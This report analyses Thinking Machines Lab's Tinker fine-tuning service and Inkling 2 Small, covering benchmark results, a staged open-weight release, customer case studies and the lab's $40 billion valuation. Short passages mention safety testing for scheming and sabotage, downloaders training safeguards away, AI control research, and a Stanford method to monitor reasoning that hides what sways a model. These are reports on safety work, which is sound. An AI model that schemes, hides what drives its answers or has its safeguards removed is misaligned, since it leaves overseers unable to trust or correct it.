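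Price is another reason to start from a model that isn't in first place. Inkling 2 Small is cheap to train, so a customer can try more learning rates or clean up the data and train again. On a specialised task, either could easily be worth more than a few points on a general programming test.

Training in many harnesses may also help a company that needs a model to adapt to its internal tools, because a model that has seen many formats should need fewer examples to learn another. This is plausible, but the programming scores can't confirm it because they come from standard tests rather than unfamiliar company software.

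None of these arguments favours Inkling 2 Small over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also has open weights and starts from slightly higher scores. Thinking Machines Lab calls the choice of a base model a qualitative judgement that combines benchmark results with the feel of using the model. For a company with a few thousand examples, the sensible course is to train both models on the same data and compare them on tasks that were in neither model's training data.

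Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised training on another task can damage a model's programming ability. A company that chooses Inkling 2 Small for programming and then trains it to follow the company's documentation style should therefore check that the model can still fix bugs.

### Results after fine-tuning

The lab has published some evidence that Inkling 2 Small responds well to training. It tested the model on several tasks based on what customers ask for, including investment analysis using public recordings of earnings calls. After 75 steps of reinforcement learning, Inkling 2 Small reached the level that Inkling-Small reached after 200, according to 智东西, and it finished with a higher score.

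This result shows that a customer could reach the target in fewer steps, but not that the new model learns faster, because a stronger model starts closer to the target. Distinguishing a better start from faster learning would require both models' scores before training and their improvement per step. The number of steps is also a poor guide to the bill, since a model that writes longer answers uses more tokens per step. The task was financial, so the result is only indirect evidence about programming.

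In another demonstration, the lab had Inkling 2 Small fine-tune another model, Qwen3.5-4B. Inkling 2 Small wrote the evaluation, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own errors. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. It lowered the Qwen model's prediction error on new data by about 15%.

This job was harder than the one Inkling did in July, when it trained itself to avoid the letter "e", because here the model had to choose between methods and recover from mistakes. Its success is evidence of programming ability and agrees with its second place on PostTrainBench, which tests the same kind of work. But it doesn't show how well Inkling 2 Small can itself be improved, which is what most of Tinker's customers need to know. A single success also doesn't show how often the model would fail at such a job, or how much of the $426 a skilled engineer would have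 saved.

### From closed to open weights

The lab released Inkling 2 Small in stages, withholding the weights until outside safety testing was complete. In the meantime, customers could fine-tune the model on Tinker but could not download their checkpoints. For the public release, the lab chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes widening access to a model step by step as evidence accumulates, because a company can't take weights back after publishing them, and whoever downloads them can try to train the safeguards away. Hosted fine-tuning is one possible step it names. On a service like Tinker, customers can already train the model on their own data, but the lab can monitor what they do and withdraw access.

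The same essay describes how the lab tested its July models. The lab ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and harmful behaviour, and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested whether it would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. The lab also fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous someone could make it, which is the most relevant test for weights that anyone can train.

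The lab concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This standard is relative, so it becomes easier to meet whenever another company publishes a stronger open model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash already scored higher than Inkling 2 Small on most of the programming tests, so the standard was fairly easy to meet in November, at least for risks that depend on programming skill.

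The weights came out roughly on schedule. Park could not find them on Hugging Face on 7 November. Unsloth dates the release to 12 November, while ModelIndex.ai's *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026) gives 9 November. By 13 November, five other companies were running the model for customers. The closed stage therefore lasted a week at most, which was long enough for outside testers to finish work they had already begun but gave the lab little chance to learn from how customers used or misused the model.

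The lab had delayed releasing a model's weights once before, in mid-July, when it previewed Inkling-Small but held back the weights for testing, as Axios reported. It published them two weeks later. Inkling 2 Mini had open weights from its first day. It is a much weaker model, so the lab may have seen less reason to wait.

After the release, customers no longer depended on Tinker to run the model. Four of the five other companies charged the same as Tinker for input and output, and PrimeIntellect charged half as much. These prices are for the original model, so a customer with an adapter would have to ask a company whether it can load the adapter.

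People can run the model on their own hardware, but it is slow. The published weights are about 393 gigabytes, according to RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small*, which collects speed measurements from people who run models at home. The fastest result was 31.6 tokens per second, for a compressed version on an Apple M3 Ultra. At that speed, generating the 150,000 tokens of an average task in the Artificial Analysis index would take about 79 minutes.

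## Who uses Tinker and what they report

Researchers were Tinker's first users, but companies have since published most of the results. In nearly every published case, training made an open model much better at the customer's own task. Only a few of the trained models clearly beat the best closed models of the time, though several came close at a much lower cost. The lab's product page doesn't identify Inkling or Inkling 2 Small as the model trained in any of its customer cases, so those cases don't show how well the November model responds to training.

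### The first research groups

At the launch, Mira Murati wrote that Tinker "brings frontier tools to researchers", as VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here* reported. Four groups had already used it, and Thinking Machines Lab described their projects:

- Princeton's Goedel team trained theorem provers, models that write mathematical proofs a computer can check.
- Grant Rotskoff's chemistry group at Stanford fine-tuned a model for chemistry reasoning tasks.
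- Berkeley's SkyRL group, whose library can now run Tinker scripts, experimented with reinforcement learning for several agents that use tools over many turns.
- Redwood Research used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B on difficult problems in AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it may be working against its users.

The lab gave no results for any of these projects in the announcement, but the Berkeley project shows why researchers wanted this kind of service. Its training loop was asynchronous, so the model could keep writing new attempts while training continued on slightly older ones. A simple upload service doesn't allow this.

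### Grants and research papers

About a month after launch, Thinking Machines Lab began offering $250 in credits per student to teachers and grants starting at $5,000 to researchers. At current prices, $250 pays for nine of the 60-million-token runs described earlier if they use Qwen3-8B, or two if they use Inkling 2 Small. Early recipients included a Stanford class that compares ways of training models to match a user's writing style, a Carnegie Mellon class on reinforcement learning, and Rotskoff's chemistry lab. Duke University's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke* describes a language-processing course whose students use Tinker in their final projects.

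The later grants are larger and closer to the lab's own interests. Granted AI's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* lists awards of $100,000, plus $25,000 in Tinker credits, for work on models that communicate with people in real time. After releasing its July models, the lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. One of the questions in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, relevant to every Tinker customer, is whether ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow task can accidentally make a model behave badly in other situations. Because the lab pays for some academic use, that use is a weak sign of demand.

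A Stanford project used a method called Counterfactual Simulation Training to try to make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor. A remark in a question, such as that a professor favours answer B, may sway a model even if the model never mentions it in its reasoning. The method rewards reasoning that helps a second model predict how the first model's answer would change if the question changed. According to Thinking Machines Lab, two rounds of training raised monitoring accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B from 68.2% to 83.5% on 800 held-out examples. The figures come from a single random seed, so a repeat could give somewhat different results.

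MIT's researchers also used Tinker to try out ideas for SDFT. In *Pioneer Agent* (2026), the user is an AI agent that keeps improving small language models already in use. The agent calls one function to train a LoRA adapter on a dataset and another to query the result, with no deployment step in between. The code includes special handling for Llama models, which Thinking Machines retired from Tinker two months after the paper appeared, so researchers can no longer repeat experiments on them there.

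### What the company results add up to

Thinking Machines Lab claims that its customers' models beat the leading general ones. To support this, it listed six areas with public results in its anniversary review: financial judgment, hardware design, search agents, specialised coding, audio analysis and predictions. It did not name the customers in the review.

The lab's product page lists named customers for five of the six areas, if AfterQuery's work counts as specialised coding. It has no audio example. The table shows the page's main results. Scores are percentages unless marked otherwise, and a dash means no figure.

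| Customer | Task | Model trained | Before | After | Best general model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater | Sorting financial documents | Qwen3-235B | 44.8 | 84.7 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| Architect Labs | Writing code for chip designs | Kimi K2.5 | 48.4 | 54.5 | 54.5 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| AfterQuery | Jobs in a computer terminal | gpt-oss-20b | 3.1 | 17.0 | – |
| Chroma | Finding evidence (F1 score) | gpt-oss-20b | – | 0.487 | 0.529 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
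| Exa | Questions that need several searches | Qwen3-4B | 50.0 | 83.9 | 77.4 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Mantic | Forecasting world events (log score) | gpt-oss-120b | 38.6 | 45.8 | slightly lower |
| Monoid Labs | Forecasting world events (error, lower is better) | DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.230 | 0.152 | 0.195 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Lightning Rod Labs | Predicting clinical events (error, lower is better) | gpt-oss-120b | 0.1994 | 0.1453 | 0.1457 (GPT-5) |

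Only Bridgewater and Monoid Labs report that their models clearly beat a leading closed model. Mantic's model did slightly better than its leading closed competitors, while Lightning Rod's and Architect Labs' models matched theirs. Chroma's did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro but better than the other models in its comparison. Exa compared its model with a much larger open one, and AfterQuery's published result doesn't include a comparison with any leading model.

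Newer closed models have also been released since these tests. Architect Labs' model tied with Claude Opus 4.6, but by November Thinking Machines Lab was comparing Inkling 2 Small with Claude Opus 5.5. A customer would have to repeat the tests to know whether its model still matches the closed ones.

### Coding and chip design

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, is building software to automate much of the manual work in chip design. It launched in June 2026 with $24 million in funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Architect Labs nabs $24M to speed up chip design projects with AI* (2026). Its model turns an English specification into Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The company used reinforcement learning to teach Kimi K2.5 to write valid Verilog for circuits that meet the specification.

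The CVDP test has 198 problems. On average, the original model solved about 96 on the first attempt and the trained model about 108, the same as Claude Opus 4.6 and four more than GPT-5.4. Architect Labs started training with easier tasks and gradually increased the difficulty, which makes it less likely that every attempt at a problem fails. The version from before this curriculum solved about 104, so the ordering may account for a third of the gain.

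The models answered without an agent harness, so they couldn't run a simulation, read the errors and correct the code as an engineer would. The 12 extra problems therefore show that the model writes better first drafts, but some of that advantage might disappear once both models can test their work. Thinking Machines retired Kimi K2.5 in July, so Architect Labs can't keep training this model on Tinker.

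AfterQuery sells training data and uses Tinker to test whether its datasets improve models. It first used supervised learning to train gpt-oss-20b on records of agents solving terminal tasks. It then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for passing the tests and for efficient solutions. Averaged over five runs, the model solved about 3 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 before this training, 12 after supervised learning, and 15 after reinforcement learning.

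Most of the improvement came from imitation, which also made the reinforcement learning more practical. By the same rough calculation as for the FrontierCode scores, all eight attempts at a task would fail 78% of the time at the original success rate. The supervised stage raised the success rate to 13.5%, at which all eight would fail 31% of the time. A customer whose model almost never succeeds therefore has good reason to start by training it on examples.

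The final model still failed about 74 of the 89 tasks, so few companies would want to use it for this work. The experiment supports AfterQuery's claim that its data helps, but AfterQuery profits if customers believe that claim.

Mercor, which sells training environments to AI labs, similarly used Tinker to check that its environments work. After 60 training steps on tasks from investment banking, law and consulting, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra fully solved 110 of 480 held-out tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark, up from 55. Trajectory, which works on agents that learn from long tasks, raised gpt-oss-120b's score on that benchmark from 5% to 25%. Its method handles feedback that arrives after the model has changed. The original version of the method reached only 16%.

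Thinking Machines Lab gives no training cost for Architect Labs or AfterQuery, so an outsider can't tell whether 12 more chip-design problems cost a few hundred dollars or a few hundred thousand.

Axiom Math uses Tinker to train a model that writes computer-checked proofs. In December 2025, its system solved all 12 problems of the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for college students. It solved eight within the competition's time window and the other four over the following days. Axiom did not publish a score from before the training, so it is unclear how much the training on Tinker contributed.

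### Financial judgment at Bridgewater

Bridgewater, a hedge fund, wanted a model to pick out the documents its investors would want to read. The work involves six tasks, including deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor and finding where the boilerplate begins in an email. The investors make these judgments easily but have trouble explaining them, so it is hard to write a good prompt.

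In Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's researchers describe first trying prompting alone. With a simple description of each task, the leading general models averaged about 50%. Instructions from Bridgewater's experts raised this to the mid-70s. It helped to have the models sort articles into three groups: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. A small company's stock market listing, for example, is financial news but matters little to an investor who follows whole economies. The gain from better prompts, roughly 25 points, was much larger than the trained model's eventual 6.5-point lead over the best general model, so it makes sense for a company to try this inexpensive step first.

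The training data was a bigger obstacle. Bridgewater bought labels from non-experts, and many were wrong. Having experts check every label would have cost too much, so the team trained a model on the labels and then tested it on the same examples. If the model's answer differed from a label it had trained on, the example was either difficult or mislabelled, and an expert reviewed it. The final test used separate documents.

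A basic version of GRPO then raised Qwen3-235B from 44.8% to 73.5%. This was a large gain, but it left the model below the best general model, at 78.2%, and below the 80% that the investors wanted. Three changes brought it to 84.7%:

- Each batch contained examples from only one task, and the tasks took turns.
- A different loss, CISPO, limited how far the p/q correction could go, with different limits for increases and decreases.
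- The training penalised the model for drifting away from a teacher. Every 20 steps, the current checkpoint became the new teacher if it had set a record on the validation data.

The team also removed each change individually, and accuracy dropped to between 72% and 75% each time. A customer that used only the basic recipe, or got one of these choices wrong, would have ended up with a worse model than the closed one it could already use. Tinker let Bridgewater's researchers test alternatives quickly, but they had to know which ones to test.

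The trained model makes about 30% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5 and costs 13.8 times less per task to run. That saving doesn't account for the training runs, the experts' time or the researchers' salaries, so the model saves money overall only if Bridgewater processes a great many documents.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the figures come from an internal evaluation. The correct answers are those Bridgewater's investors would choose, which no general model has had the chance to learn. The test fairly measures what Bridgewater needs, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model understands finance better than GPT-5.5. The researchers also found that GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only slightly more accurate. This suggests the fine-tuned model's lead could last for a while, because a stronger general model still wouldn't know the firm's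 preferences.

### Mantic's forecasting model

Mantic forecasts events in areas such as geopolitics and technology, where there is often too little data for ordinary statistics. A typical question is whether the United States will attack Venezuela before 2026. Its research agents first collect relevant information, then a language model reasons about it and gives a probability. In its account for Thinking Machines Lab, Mantic says it had been using general models for the second step and wanted to know whether a specially trained one would do better.

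Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. It collected the research for each question in advance. The model received a larger reward for putting more probability on what really happened. retrain's *Tinker forecasting note*, a developer's commentary on the project, discusses the argument for basing this reward on the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

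Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, if an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

The Brier score also can't exceed 1. With a logarithmic score, which has no such limit, one confident forecast that turns out wrong can overwhelm the rest of a batch. Forecasts also tie less often than programs that pass or fail, since forecasts of 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4 all get different rewards. Small groups of attempts may therefore be enough, according to retrain.

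Mantic tested the model on questions from the second quarter of 2025 in a benchmark run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the leading general models that Mantic tested.

The 7.2 points are easier to interpret as probabilities. A logarithmic score with those two fixed points must be 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is now the probability given to the actual outcome. The model gave the actual outcome a geometric average probability of about 65% before training and 69% after it. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous quarter, scores 22.3, which corresponds to an average probability of about 58%. Training increased the model's lead in score over this rule by 44%.

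The improvement mainly brought a weaker model up to the level of stronger ones. The trained model was more useful in combination with others because it tended to make different mistakes. It and Grok 4 contributed the most to the best mixture of models.

Mantic's best-known success was in the Metaculus Cup in autumn 2025, when its system beat the community forecast and most professional forecasters. The system used general models without any fine-tuning, so the result is not evidence that Tinker improves forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws on Metaculus's analyses and about 80 other sources, concludes that AI systems forecast better than the public but worse than the best forecasters.

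Thinking Machines Lab has since published a smaller version of the task for other customers. *Forecasting with RL* makes two passes through 1,024 training questions. Most of the improvement comes in the first pass, so customers can stop there and skip about half the training.

### Two other forecasting projects

Monoid Labs reports a larger advantage over general models than Mantic does, but its evidence is weaker. The test had only 100 questions, and the company changed the model's tools and training data along the way, so the gain doesn't come from training alone. The untrained model's error of 0.230 was also hardly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

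Another risk of testing on past events is that a search tool may find an article written after the outcome. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, which appears to describe the same project, says that financial data and Google Trends are the easiest sources to restrict to what was available at the time. The developer also recalls that it was hard at first to get any improvement. That became easier once the time-restricted environment worked. The developer could then train the model to predict actual outcomes instead of relying on prices from the betting site Polymarket, which are a more stable but biased target.

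Lightning Rod Labs trained gpt-oss-120b to predict from a patient's notes whether the patient would later need dialysis, a blood transfusion or a ventilator. On 500 held-out questions, the model's *calibration error* fell by 69%. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration matters to a hospital deciding how many ventilators to keep ready. Lightning Rod tested the model on past cases, though, and says the results don't establish how it would perform in a clinic.

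### Search agents that save time and money

Several companies mainly wanted a faster or cheaper model, which fits the lab's account of what business customers ask for. Glean, which sells search software to businesses, trained a small Nvidia model called Waldo to plan searches through a company's documents. Glean reports that each call to Waldo takes about 250 milliseconds, compared with about 3 seconds for its default model. The whole system became only about twice as fast, though, and used 25% fewer tokens. One reason is that a leading general model still writes every answer, according to Glean's *Adaptive reasoning*. Glean therefore uses Waldo alongside a closed model to reduce the number of tokens it buys.

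Chroma (2026) trained its model, Context-1, for questions that need several searches, where the result of one search determines the next. The F1 score in the table combines how much of the retrieved material is relevant with how much of the relevant material the model found. Context-1 scored 8% lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro but cost about 0.3 cents per query, a twentieth as much. For a company that handles millions of searches, the savings probably justify the lower score.

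Outsiders could not check Chroma's figures when the model came out because, according to the model card reproduced by FriendliAI, repeating the published results required Chroma's own harness, which was not yet public. Exa's test used 200 questions, with 200 attempts at each. Its trained 4-billion-parameter model beat one nearly 60 times as large when both used Exa's search tools, but the larger model had no special training for the task.

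Krea, which makes image-generation tools, trained Qwen3.8-27B to expand short ideas into detailed prompts. It says the model matched Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90% of cases, ran 15 to 30 times faster and cost a tenth as much. The speed figure also reflects other optimisations, and Krea supplied no evaluation protocol, so this is the least well supported of the company results.

### Selection and less flattering results

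Thinking Machines Lab chooses which projects to feature. In November 2025, it invited users to submit their work and asked for rigorous evaluations and "transparent results over novelty or hype". This request probably improved the write-ups, many of which include useful warnings about their limits, but it is unlikely to have brought in many failed projects. The customers quoted on the product page all praise the service, mostly for letting a small team work without its own infrastructure. Hammad Bashir, Chroma's chief technology officer, said the company's small team could not have managed the project without Tinker.

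Ramp Labs, part of a company that sells corporate cards, reported a less dramatic result. To answer questions in several subjects, it compared training a separate model for each subject, with a classifier to choose between them, with training a single model on everything. The separate models scored 72% on mathematics, 58% on natural science and 52% on social science, compared with 68%, 55% and 50% for the single model. Ramp Labs considered the two roughly equal in accuracy and preferred the separate models because the single one took about three times as long to train. Tinker charges by the token, so splitting a job into parallel runs saves time but not necessarily money.

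Fine-tuning can also achieve almost nothing. Genentech's *Scaling laws & LLM optimization* describes attempts to raise the biology benchmark score of gpt-oss-120b, the same model that Mantic and Lightning Rod trained. Supervised training raised the score by 0.001, and adding GRPO brought the total gain to 0.008. Genentech may not have used Tinker, but the result shows that a base model that improves well with training on one task may barely improve on another. A few inexpensive trial runs on a customer's own data are a better guide than another company's success.

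### How many customers Tinker has

The lab's product page names 15 users (13 companies and two universities) but doesn't give a total. The lab's October figure of tens of thousands of simultaneous requests is a poor guide to the number of customers, because a single step of the cookbook's DeepCoder run involves 1,024 attempts.

Bridgewater is the only one of the 13 companies that isn't a technology business, and even it relied on its own AI research group. The others mostly build AI products or supply data and training environments to companies that do, and they are likely to employ people who already know how to train models. The published cases are good evidence that teams with this expertise find Tinker useful, but much less evidence that an ordinary insurer or manufacturer would.

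## Tinker's revenue and the case for a $40 billion valuation

Thinking Machines Lab is trying to raise money at a valuation of $40 billion. Press reports put its revenue between $100 million and several hundred million dollars a year, and nearly all of it seems to come from Tinker. At that valuation, investors would be paying mostly for future growth.

### The funding rounds

Reports on start-up funding use two kinds of valuation. The *pre-money* valuation is what the company and its investors agree the company is worth before the new investment, and the *post-money* valuation adds the new money. If investors put $2 billion into a company with a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, they own a sixth of a company worth $12 billion.

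The lab's first round had those terms, so some articles value the lab at $10 billion and others at $12 billion. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported in June that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had led the round, with Accel and Conviction Partners among the other investors. The lab's backers also include Nvidia and, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out, the venture arm of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in chips. The lab had no product at the time of the first round, so its investors were paying for Murati's team and plans.

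| Date | New money | Valuation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion pre-money | Completed |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Up to $5 billion | $50 billion or more | Talks failed |
| March 2026 | Undisclosed sum from Nvidia | Undisclosed | Completed |
| September 2026 | First report at least $1 billion, then $5–6 billion | At least $40 billion pre-money | In talks |
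| November 2026 | $5 billion | $40 billion pre-money | No report of completion by early December |

The lab went back to investors after launching Tinker. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars* reported that it was trying to raise as much as $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* adds that by November 2025, about a month after the launch, the lab was discussing valuations as high as $60 billion. In January 2026 five employees left within a week, and investors grew uneasy, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. The talks ended without a deal.

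The current round became public on 3 September 2026, when The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the lab was seeking at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, and that Accel was in talks to lead. According to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*, The Information later reported that the lab was seeking between $5 billion and $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. TechCrunch, PYMNTS and others had already published the smaller figure, so articles about the same talks give very different amounts.

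Amir Efrati, a reporter at The Information, wrote on X that the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its investors about the talks. A venture firm has good reason not to mislead the people whose money it manages, so the report probably describes the talks accurately. But Andreessen Horowitz already owns shares in the lab and benefits from a high price, and the terms could still change.

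Business Insider reported in early November that the lab was close to raising $5 billion at the same $40 billion valuation, with Accel leading. It cited several people familiar with the negotiations and said the round could close soon, according to Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), an Albanian-language summary. Стаценко (2026) gave the same amount and valuation on 6 November in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, on the Russian business site rb.ru. No outlet had reported by early December that the round had closed. The press had also reported on the lab's previous attempt to raise about $5 billion, which then failed.

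Realiteti also wrote that the lab had released a new version of Tinker that Thursday, with better coding. That was 5 November, so the "new version" was Inkling 2 Small. The coding update can't be the reason for the $40 billion price, because The Information had reported that figure two months earlier. At most, it helped the lab in the final negotiations.

PYMNTS calls the new valuation a fourfold increase because it compares the two pre-money figures. The first investors' gain would be smaller. They paid $2 billion for a sixth of the company, and a sixth of $40 billion is $6.7 billion, or 3.3 times what they paid. The actual multiple would be slightly lower, because any shares the lab has issued since then, such as those for Nvidia's March investment, reduce the first investors' percentage.

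### The Nvidia agreement

On 10 March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) and Nvidia announced a multi-year agreement to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI computers, and they aim to start in early 2027. One gigawatt of these machines uses about as much electricity as roughly 750,000 homes need, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). The lab will use them to train its own models and run its platforms for customisable AI, which would include Tinker. The two companies also plan to design training and serving systems for Nvidia's hardware.

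Nvidia also made what the announcement called a "significant investment" in the lab. The companies didn't disclose how much Nvidia invested or what the computing will cost. The announcement also doesn't specify who will own the machines or when the full gigawatt will be running.

The likely cost far exceeds what the lab has raised. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said one gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs up to $50 billion. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times valued the chip supply alone at tens of billions of dollars. A $5 billion round would cover about a tenth of the $50 billion figure, and the $1 billion in the first September report would have covered a fiftieth.

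The lab will probably rent much of this capacity. PYMNTS reports that the lab wants the new money for training models, renting computing infrastructure and hiring. Renting spreads the cost over several years, but the owner of a $50 billion data centre would still have to charge at least $10 billion a year, before electricity and profit, to recover the cost in five years. That is 20 times the lab's revenue, even if its revenue is $500 million. The lab could add machines in stages as demand grows, and the real cost may be well below Huang's upper figure. But to use a full gigawatt, it will almost certainly need either much more revenue or further funding.

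### What Tinker earns

TechCrunch, relying on one source, reported in September that the lab's annualised revenue was more than $100 million. The Information put it at at least a few hundred million dollars, according to PYMNTS, and one of its reporters, Stephanie Palazzolo, also described it as in the hundreds of millions. The two reports are compatible, because TechCrunch gave only a minimum. The news site RuntimeWire cautioned that the higher figure comes from people close to the business and is unaudited.

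*Annualised revenue* is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If customers paid the lab $25 million in August, its annualised revenue would be $300 million, even if it had earned much less over the previous twelve months. The measure works best for subscriptions, where most of this month's customers will pay again next month. But Tinker charges by the token, so a company may spend heavily while it trains a model and very little afterwards, especially if it runs the model somewhere else.

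Price changes may also have affected the figure. The July price rise came less than two months before the reports, and the lab later cut some prices again. If the estimate used August revenue, part of it reflected prices that no longer apply. An investor could check this by asking for monthly token sales, which the lab has not published.

Nearly all the revenue seems to come from Tinker. PYMNTS, citing The Information, says the lab makes money by selling businesses tools to customise AI models with their own data, while its open-weight models are free. The Next Web also identifies Tinker as the lab's source of income. But there is no public breakdown of how much customers spend on training versus running finished models. The split matters to investors because a company that runs its model on Tinker every day is a steadier customer than one that trains a model once.

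The cookbook's DeepCoder run would cost about $2,700 at Tinker's current prices, under the earlier assumption about the length of its programs. For Tinker to bring in $300 million a year, customers would have to start about 300 runs of that size every day. If they did only supervised training on Inkling 2 Small, at $90 for a run of 60 million tokens, they would need more than 9,000 runs a day.

If the reported revenue is right, a fairly small group of heavy users probably supplies much of it. To produce that much, five hundred customers would have to spend an average of $600,000 a year each, which is plausible for AI companies that train models constantly but not for a business trying out fine-tuning. Losing a few heavy users could therefore reduce revenue quickly. Investors in the round can ask to see the customer accounts, but outsiders can't.

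### What the price requires

How expensive the lab looks depends heavily on its revenue, which is uncertain. The table compares the $40 billion valuation with four possible levels of annual revenue. The last column shows how much revenue would have to grow to reach $2 billion, which would make the valuation 20 times revenue.

| Annual revenue | $40 billion as a multiple of revenue | Growth needed to reach $2 billion |
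|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 400 | 20 times |
| $300 million | 133 | 6.7 times |
| $500 million | 80 | 4 times |
| $900 million | 44 | 2.2 times |

The Next Web puts the valuation at roughly 80 to 400 times revenue. The upper end assumes revenue of $100 million, the minimum in TechCrunch's report. The Information's phrase "hundreds of millions" normally means at least $200 million, which would make the multiple no higher than 200. The phrase "at least a few hundred million" suggests about $300 million, for a multiple of about 133.

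If revenue doubled every year, the lab would need a little under three years to grow from $300 million to $2 billion, and more than four years starting from $100 million. Tinker has grown faster than that so far. It had no paying customers when it launched in October 2025, and eleven months later reporters were describing revenue in the hundreds of millions. But a new product's first-year growth is weak evidence of how fast it will grow later, because the customers who most want it usually sign up first.

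Reaching $2 billion in annual revenue would justify the price investors are paying now but wouldn't give them a profit. An investment of $5 billion would raise the valuation to $45 billion and buy about 11% of the company. To triple their money, these investors would need the lab to be worth $135 billion. At 20 times revenue, that means $6.75 billion a year, more than 22 times the $300 million estimate. The lab would need even more revenue than this because it would probably issue more shares to pay for computing, which would reduce the investors' percentage.

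Tinker also has to pay for GPUs whenever customers train or run a model, whereas a software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost. The lab does not publish its margins. If computing took 60 cents of every dollar, $2 billion in revenue would leave $800 million for research, salaries and other expenses, and a $40 billion valuation would be 50 times that amount. An investor who valued Tinker at a typical software company's multiple of revenue could therefore overestimate its value considerably.

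### The investors' case

The investors have said little in public about their reasoning. In the March announcement of a deal to supply the lab with Nvidia chips, Huang said it had "brought together a world-class team to advance the frontier of AI". He was praising a customer, six months before the $40 billion talks became public, so his comments are no evidence that $40 billion is a fair price. Nvidia also presents its involvement as support for American developers of open-source AI, according to The Next Web. Most of the detailed case for the valuation comes from the lab itself or from commentators.

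Part of the case is that free models bring paying customers to Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab said it published Inkling's weights so that people could "make it their own", and in the same announcement it invited readers to try the model on Tinker. A developer might download the model, find that it almost meets their company's needs, and pay to train it further. Commentators have inferred this strategy from how the lab makes its money. The strategy is sensible, but there is little evidence yet that it works. None of the published customer cases lists Inkling as the model trained, and a free model can just as easily bring customers to one of the other companies that run it.

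The lab's own models could still protect Tinker's business. Tinker depends on open-weight models, most of which come from other companies. If those companies stopped publishing their best models, Tinker would have less to offer unless the lab could supply good ones itself. This is a reason to spend money on models that earn nothing directly, though they would do more to preserve Tinker's revenue than to increase it.

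Another part of the case is that companies want models they can shape and control. Murati said in the March announcement that the partnership would help the lab build "AI that people can shape and make their own". Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* describes Tinker as an infrastructure layer between model developers and raw GPUs. On that view, the lab can earn money from training whichever open model its customers prefer, so it doesn't need the best model itself.

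Tinker's revenue is the strongest evidence that this demand exists. Hundreds of millions of dollars in yearly spending would mean that many teams, or a few very large ones, find the service worth paying for, whereas the customer stories in the lab's marketing could be rare successes. But the total doesn't show how widespread the demand is. Most of the named customers are AI companies, and there may not be enough of those to support $2 billion a year, so Tinker may also need banks, insurers and manufacturers.

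Huang's remark about the team reflects the third argument, that few groups can do this work. Rival companies' offers to members of the lab's founding team support him. The American Bazaar, citing Business Insider, reported in June 2026 that these offers had gone well into nine figures, in cash and shares over several years. Investors have also paid high prices for other research teams. According to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026), that lab, founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October at four times its January valuation. It aims to train AI with less data and computing.

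### A high price even for an AI company

Efrati described the September price as lower than the lab wanted but still high for such a young company, especially relative to its revenue. The usual reply is that investors are paying for future revenue and that AI companies can grow unusually fast. Modal, a cloud company for AI developers, is a useful comparison because it also sells computing and Accel led its latest round. Stanciuc (2026), in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*, reported that Modal's valuation had more than tripled in five months. A successful business in this market can therefore gain value quickly, but Modal's investors paid less than 16 times annualised revenue.

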